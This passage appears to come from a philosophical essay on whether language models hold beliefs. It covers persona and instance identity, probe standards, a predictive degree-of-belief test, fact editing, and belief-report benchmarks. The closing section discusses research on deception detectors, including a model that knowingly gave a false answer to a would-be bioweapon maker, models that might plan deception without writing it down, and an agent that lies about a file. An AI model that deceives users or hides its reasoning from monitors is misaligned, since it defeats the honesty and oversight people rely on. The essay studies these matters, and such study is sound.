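| Physical instance | a piece of hardware running the model | one conversation may use many machines, and one machine may serve many conversations |
| Virtual instance | the model's processing of one conversation | its character may change halfway through |
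| Thread | the whole conversation, even if a second model takes over | only the text passes from one model to the other |
| Instance-persona | the part of a conversation in which one character is active | starts out with another character's memories |
| Model-persona | whatever in a model produces one character, across all its conversations | can hold opposite beliefs in different conversations |

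Other lists are possible. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) mentions one that includes a collective and a lineage.

In the abstract of a talk at Caltech, Chalmers argues that we talk to "thread-bound quasi-agents", which have at least quasi-beliefs. This means roughly that we can interpret their behaviour as that of a believer. He draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, whose characters have one set of memories at work and another at home. A model in two conversations is similar, since neither conversation need contain anything from the other.

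Beckmann and Butlin prefer virtual instances to threads because, when a company switches models in mid-conversation, the new model receives the text but not the old model's internal state. As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them later. These results can include something like a plan. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a pattern standing for "rabbit" became active before it had written the first word of the next line, and the line ended in "rabbit". If a different model had taken over after "His hunger", it would have received those words but not the plan, and might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that if such a conversation contains any minds, it contains two in succession.

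The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that even a single conversation with a model has a lasting subject. He thinks that little except the transcript connects one step of the processing with the next, so the character we seem to talk to is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin answer that when Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, makes a prediction after 100 tokens, it draws on 64,000 separate links to those tokens. The number alone proves little, since a spreadsheet can have as many links, but the "rabbit" case suggests that some of them carry the information a plan would need.

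*Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) argues that we predict a conversation most efficiently by ascribing mental states to the character, and that on a view like Dennett's this is enough for the character to exist and have a mind. Beckmann and Butlin add some evidence from inside a model. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious, and altered the model's stored results for its own earlier replies without changing the text. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", while the altered one always called itself a "language model". So the character depends partly on something stored inside the model. They call the experiment preliminary, and it tested only one model.

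A new character need not be a new mind. After an iron rod went through his skull, the railway worker Phineas Gage changed so much that people said he was "no longer Gage", but we normally think he was the same person with a different personality. *This Is So Claude!* points out that a mechanism can repeatedly activate the same disposition without unifying everything it affects into one lasting subject. Beckmann and Butlin are left with three candidates: the virtual instance and the two kinds of persona.

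### One chatbot, two conversations

We don't need to choose between these to see why the choice matters. Suppose Ann shows a chatbot a notice that the city museum will be shut tomorrow, and it plans her a day in the park. In a separate conversation, Ben shows the same chatbot a later notice that the museum will open after all, and it sends him there. Two people might now report:

1. The chatbot believes that the museum will be open tomorrow.
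2. The chatbot does not believe that the museum will be open tomorrow.

The two statements contradict each other if "the chatbot" refers to the same thing in both. But if the first is about the virtual instance in Ben's conversation and the second is about the one in Ann's, both can be true. The model itself has no belief about tomorrow's opening hours, because its training ended before either notice appeared, but it may still have beliefs about Paris. Chalmers suggests that a network's standing beliefs would be in its weights, which all its conversations share, and that its active judgements would be in its activity at a particular moment.

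If the subject is a model-persona, such as the helpful assistant across all its conversations, we have to say which conversation a belief report is about. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to a person who believes different things at different times. Reports that the persona believes something in one conversation and doesn't in another don't conflict, just as "Ann believed it on Monday" doesn't conflict with "Ann didn't believe it on Tuesday".

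This treatment should not remove every contradiction. Suppose the chatbot tells Ben in one reply that the museum will be open and in the next, with no new information, that it will be shut. We could remove the contradiction by inventing a separate subject for each reply, but we could also make Ann consistent by counting her as a new person whenever she contradicted herself.

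## What tests on language models show

If a chatbot tells Ben that the museum will be open and then, with no new information, that it will be shut, we have little reason to say it believes either claim. The better its answers and choices fit together, the stronger the case that they reflect a belief. Researchers can look for this fit in what a model writes or in its network's activity, but they first have to decide what would count as finding a belief.

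Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, recommend looking inside the network, because the usual ways of measuring human beliefs don't work on a language model. To find out whether Ann thinks rain is more likely than a train strike, we can let her choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if there is a strike. A language model can't receive the dollar, and it is unclear whether it would care about money. But researchers can read and change every number in its network, which nobody can do with Ann's brain.

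They also reject the popular argument that there is nothing to look for because a language model only predicts the next word. Training rewards accurate prediction, but this doesn't tell us how the model predicts. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, and tracking the truth helped them do so. A model might likewise track the truth because this helps it predict text.

The main tool is a *probe*, a small separate program that receives some of the network's activity while the model processes a sentence. The probe is meant to detect, from that activity alone, whether the model treats the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief. Each can be met to different degrees.

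| Standard | What it requires | Example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | the probe's verdicts are mostly right where the model should know the answer | it is right about "Paris is the capital of France" but not about sentences containing "not" |
| Coherence | equivalent sentences get the same verdict, and a sentence and its negation get opposite ones | it accepts "the cup is to the right of the dog" and rejects "the dog is to the left of the cup" |
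| Uniformity | one way of reading the activity works for every subject | it works for numbers but not for cities |
| Use | the model relies on the state when it produces its output | researchers reverse the state and the answers stay the same |

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did well on simple factual sentences, none of them negated. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested the probes on negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after they had trained the probes on some other negated sentences. So the probes had detected something that correlates with truth in simple sentences but isn't truth.

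Researchers can only train a probe on settled facts, and it is hard to keep the probe from learning something else those facts have in common besides being true. For example, most of them are easy to check online, and most Westerners believe them. Researchers can test coherence even without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that accepts "it is even" should reject "it is odd". However, a probe that had instead learned to detect what most Westerners believe could also pass a test of coherence.

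Perfect coherence is too strict a requirement, since wording also affects what people are willing to believe. Uniformity seems to be more a convenience for researchers than a requirement for belief. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern separating true from false statements about cities changed when the statements were negative. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity, but allow that a model could track the truth piecemeal and that better tools might make the pieces easier to read.

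To test whether a model uses a supposed belief, researchers alter the belief and see what happens. For example, a model might recommend taking an umbrella in the rain. If researchers shift its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false" and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that state. But we rarely know what else goes into a model's answer. For instance, true beliefs would help both a model designed to inform us and one designed to mislead us, but the two would use them differently.

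### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder ask how well a belief predicts what a model writes, without examining the inside of the network. If a model has a degree of belief that a patient has kidney disease, a single number between 0 and 1 should predict all its answers about that patient.

They tested nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, on 500 cases in each of three domains:

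- whether a patient in an American health survey has chronic kidney disease;
- whether a certain player in a game of Werewolf, in which players hide their roles, is secretly a werewolf;
- whether the average result of a social science experiment was higher in one condition than in the other.

Each model received 16 prompts about each case. Three asked for a probability, and 13 asked for a decision. Twelve of the decision prompts formed four sets of three, and the prompts in each set differed only in how they described the stakes. In one set, the first prompt tells the model to screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%. The second offers a bet that wins 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. The third says that missing a sick patient is 4 times as bad as screening a healthy one. Someone who cares only about the average result should say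 yes to all three if they think the probability of disease is above 20%, and no to all three if they think it is below 20%.

For each yes-or-no prompt, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit(probability of "yes") = a + b × logit(z),

where z is the degree of belief and logit(x) is the logarithm of x/(1 − x). The numbers a and b belong to the prompt and stay the same for every patient, while z belongs to the patient and stays the same for every prompt. Suppose that b is 2 and that a puts the switching point at 20%. The model then says yes 16% of the time when z is 10%, half the time when z is 20%, and 75% of the time when z is 30%. Since b has to be positive, a higher degree of belief can never make "yes" less likely. Without a restriction like this the test would be worthless, because a single number with unlimited decimal places could encode any pattern of answers at all.

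They estimate a and b from one group of cases. For a new case, they infer z from the model's three likelihood answers and predict its 13 decisions, or infer z from the decisions and predict the likelihood answers. Two measures of success are *concordance*, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order (guessing would score 0.5), and R², the share of the variation in the answers that the predictions explain. The most capable models had concordances of 0.8 to 0.95 and R² values of 60% to 90%. Less capable models did much worse on both, and the scores broadly rose with general capability.

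A harder test is whether the number still predicts answers in unfamiliar conditions. Smolin and Wilder estimated the formula from two ways of describing the stakes and predicted answers to the third. They also estimated it from two domains and predicted answers in the remaining one, then combined both changes. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked the yes and no answers almost perfectly, with R² values of roughly 0.6 to 0.8. For weaker models, the predictions were much less accurate. Success in unfamiliar conditions is better evidence of belief than success on familiar prompts, because a belief is supposed to combine with any new stakes.

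Using two numbers for each case instead of one did not help either. For the best models, the answer to a plain request for a probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before saying yes when the decision was described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may still have degrees of belief, but not ones that work like probabilities.

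The tests also measured how much information a model's decisions give about the patient's real condition beyond what the inferred degree of belief gives. For capable models, they gave hardly any more, less than 5% on the relative measure used. The robot M was similar, since the door affected what it did at closing time only through the register.

A model's decisions alone don't settle the inferred number, just as the choices of the delivery robot with the umbrella fitted both a 20% and a 50% belief in rain. Smolin and Wilder fix the scale by assuming that the probability a model reports equals, on average, its degree of belief. This is reasonable if the model is trying to answer truthfully, but they didn't derive it from the model's decisions.

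They then asked whether the belief belongs to the network or to one run of it. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about 30 cases in each domain, five times per case, and asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. That gave 750 answers per model in each domain. About half the variation in the answers to a single case depended on which piece of reasoning the model was continuing. In a second experiment, with 20 pieces of reasoning per case, answers that followed the same reasoning usually predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning, but even predictions from different reasoning did better than chance. The network seems to supply a common tendency, and each run reaches its own opinion, much as Ann might reach different estimates if she could think a hard question through twice from the start.

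Smolin and Wilder say they evaluate belief "in purely predictive terms", and that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models believe anything. On an interpretationist view like Dennett's, a sceptic who accepted the results would have little basis for denying that the models have beliefs. All their questions have two possible answers and call for a single decision, so we don't know how well the method would work for a belief about why a server crashed, or over a week of work. They also left out any case where they couldn't read all 16 answers, which excluded 37% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B.

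### Boards, edited facts and reversed questions

The clearest internal evidence comes from a 2023 study in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. Using probes, they could still tell from the network's activity which discs were where. When they altered the activity as if a disc had changed colour, the network began to predict moves that would be legal on the altered board. This meets the standard of use about as well as anything could, because the rules of Othello determine exactly which predictions should change. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, the test is less simple for beliefs in general, because no set of rules determines what a model should write if it stops believing that umbrellas keep people dry.

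Finding which concepts are active in a network doesn't show how they are combined, a problem Russell would have recognised. Chalmers observes that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". In 2024 Jiahai Feng and colleagues developed *propositional probes*, which are designed to detect both the concepts and how they are combined. When a model has read "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", such a probe is meant to recover that Greg is the nurse, not just that the text mentions Greg, Laura, a nurse and a physicist. The probes' outputs often matched the text even when misleading instructions had led the model to answer wrongly.

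But this shows what the model takes the text to say, not whether it believes the text. Ann can also keep track of who the nurse is in a novel without believing the story. Chalmers makes the general point that a system could represent one proposition as a goal, as a belief or as a supposition for the sake of argument, with very different results.

Other researchers have tried to change a model's beliefs. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues found a way to edit single facts by changing a network's connection strengths, so that a model would, for instance, complete sentences as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome. Such edits can carry over to some rewordings, but they often fail on others, or on reversed questions, such as which famous tower is in Rome. Ordinary training has a similar weakness. Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4 could often name a celebrity's parent but was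 much worse at naming the celebrity when given the parent.

A newer way to implant a false belief in a model is to train it on many documents from an imaginary world in which the belief is true. According to Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a study by Slocum and colleagues found that this works only sometimes and is most likely to fail with implausible claims. They conclude that researchers can't assume a model believes something just because they have trained it to. Researchers have to test an implanted belief in the same way as any other.

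Failing the reversed question is closer to failing to exchange equivalent sentences than to Hammurabi's failure to know that his two names for Venus named the same thing. The reversed question uses the same names as the original, so there is no missing identity to learn. However, the step from "Mary is Tom's mother" to "Tom is Mary's son" is much easier than proving Fermat's Last Theorem.

Berglund and colleagues found that models can usually answer the reversed question if the original sentence is in the prompt. So they can draw the inference, but they don't retrieve the fact when they start from the other name. Similarly, a person who has learned French vocabulary from French to English may be unable to recall the French words from the English ones, and we would still say that she knows some French. It seems fair to say that such a model has the belief in a limited form, because it can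 retrieve the fact from only one of the two names.

If an edit changes only how a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the model still sends tourists to Paris to see the tower, then the model has acquired a habit of completing that phrase and not a belief about where the tower is. Other models will get the directions right but the time zone wrong, and we may have no good reason to draw the line between habit and belief in one place instead of another.

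Smolin and Wilder's method could help separate these cases, though they didn't use it for this. We could ask a model many questions about the same thing under two names. If one number predicts all the answers, the names make no difference to what the model believes. If we need two numbers, one for each name, and these predict well, the model resembles Hammurabi. If the answers still vary with the wording in ways that neither number predicts, the model probably has no single belief about the thing.

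### Keeping "I believe that p" apart from p

Another kind of test measures how well models understand reports of what other people believe. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced KaBLE, a test of 13,000 questions in 13 tasks, and tried it on 15 models. By the time their journal article came out in November 2025, they had tested 24, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek. The table gives average results from Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), where "newer" means GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and later models.

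| | Newer models | Older models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in checking true statements | 91.1% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy in checking false statements | 91.5% | 71.5% |
| How much less likely they were to acknowledge "I believe that p" when p was false | 34.3% | 38.6% |
| Reduction in accuracy for "Mary believes that p" | 1.6% | 15.5% |

James Zou, who led the research, gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). He tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes we use. ChatGPT explains that this is a myth instead of answering "10%". Zou says reasoning models have similar trouble.

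A model that accepted your statement "I believe that p" exactly when p is true would be treating "I believe that" as the identity function, the first column in our table of four. The models in the study tend towards this but don't do it consistently. Their truth-functional circuits don't explain the mistake, because the newer models run on the same kind of circuits when the question is about Mary, and then they rarely make it. They seem to handle the logic of belief reports well enough but tend to correct the person they are talking to.

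A retest from August 2026, *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase*, supports this. It gave ten models the first-person task, with 500 true and 500 false claims, and varied the verb. The average gap in accuracy ranged from 50 points in favour of true claims to 14 points in favour of false ones. It shrank or reversed with negative verbs such as "don't believe" and "seriously doubt". A habit of correcting people would produce roughly this pattern, since a user who doubts a false claim is right and doesn't need correcting. Individual models may do much better or worse than the average.

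Other recent tests are harder to pass by using a shortcut. In a test from *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026), one character has a false belief about a colour and a second character knows the truth. The model has to say what the second character thinks the first believes. Both colours appear in the text in random order, so the model can't pass by copying a word or choosing the last colour mentioned. Models not yet trained to follow instructions failed at every size tested and gave the true colour. Models with that training passed if they had about 7 billion parameters or more, and the frontier models made no errors. The paper warns that the models without instruction training may do the necessary computation without showing it in their answers.

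A model that answers one question about a belief correctly can still fail another question about the same belief. *frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test that asks about the same belief in several ways and gives a strict score for getting every version right. The best strict score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3. GPT-5.5 now scores 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people. People did almost equally well on each version, whereas models did better at saying what somebody believes than at listing everyone who could answer a question.

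None of these scores directly measures whether a model has beliefs. In the original first-person KaBLE task, the right answer to "Do I believe that p?" is always yes, because the user has just said so, and a program that always printed "yes" would get full marks. Conversely, three-year-olds usually fail tests about other people's false beliefs, but nobody doubts that they have beliefs themselves. It is possible to have beliefs without the grasp of the concept of belief that reporting them requires.

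The mistakes may be better evidence of belief than the successes. ChatGPT's reply to Zou that the 10% figure is a myth gets his belief wrong but includes a fact about brains that he didn't ask for. If ChatGPT relies on that fact consistently in other conversations, it goes some way towards believing*, in Schwitzgebel's sense, that we use more than 10% of our brains.

### Which answer is the real belief?

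ChatGPT's reply to Zou counts as evidence only if we take it at face value. Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, ran into this problem when they considered how to test a lie detector for AI. For such a test, researchers need examples that are definitely lies and examples that definitely aren't. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false, so researchers first need to know what the model believes.

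We can often manage this with animals by starting from their needs, as Dennett did. Smith and colleagues point out that with language models we are usually unsure of both their desires and their beliefs, and have only their behaviour to go on.

Role-play is one thing that makes these tests hard to interpret. A prompt from MASK, a set of honesty tests, casts the model as a Secret Service agent who guards classified documents and knows of a security incident. The President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it was, but surrounded the answer with descriptions of the agent's rigid posture and steady voice. MASK would count this as dishonest, but it reads more like fiction, and a novelist isn't lying when a character does. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be likely to write prompts like these, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. When they told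 Gemini it could stop role-playing, it almost always went back to describing itself as Gemini.

A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company. Gemini kept saying so under questioning, and gave up the claim only when shown strong evidence or given prompts designed to break its instructions. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect, which suggests that it wasn't just obeying orders. They think that Gemini had changed its mind about which model it was. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest mistake, but someone who assumed that Gemini held the same belief here as in another conversation would have called it a lie.

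In a third case, a user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the right answer will help him make a biological weapon, and asks for a single letter. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt his plans. It apparently knew that its answer was false, but it can hardly have been trying to fool him. Smith and colleagues suspect that it was looking for a compromise between refusing and following the instruction. They also allow that it may have wanted to deceive him but been unable to avoid saying so.

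If Ann says that the shop is shut and then sets off for it with her shopping bag, we judge from her actions that she thinks it is open. A chatbot that only produces text gives us no separate actions to judge by. Asking again in different words helps if a model is merely inconsistent, but not if it is keeping up a lie, because a good liar gives consistent answers. Smolin and Wilder's 16 prompts have the same limitation. A model that pretended throughout to think kidney disease unlikely could give 16 answers that perfectly fitted a low degree of belief, and we would mistake the pretence for its real belief.

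For now, researchers can often read a model's intentions in the reasoning it writes before answering. Smith and colleagues think this works reasonably well for current models. But written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and later models may be able to plan a deception without writing it down. A probe might detect a lie that doesn't show in the text, but to confirm that it does, researchers would need definite examples of lies, which they lack.

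Smith and colleagues see some hope in studying agents that act as well as talk. If a coding agent tells its user that a file doesn't exist and then opens the file, its action is evidence against what it said, just as Ann's shopping bag is in her case. We would still have to check that the agent hadn't found the file after telling the user it didn't exist.
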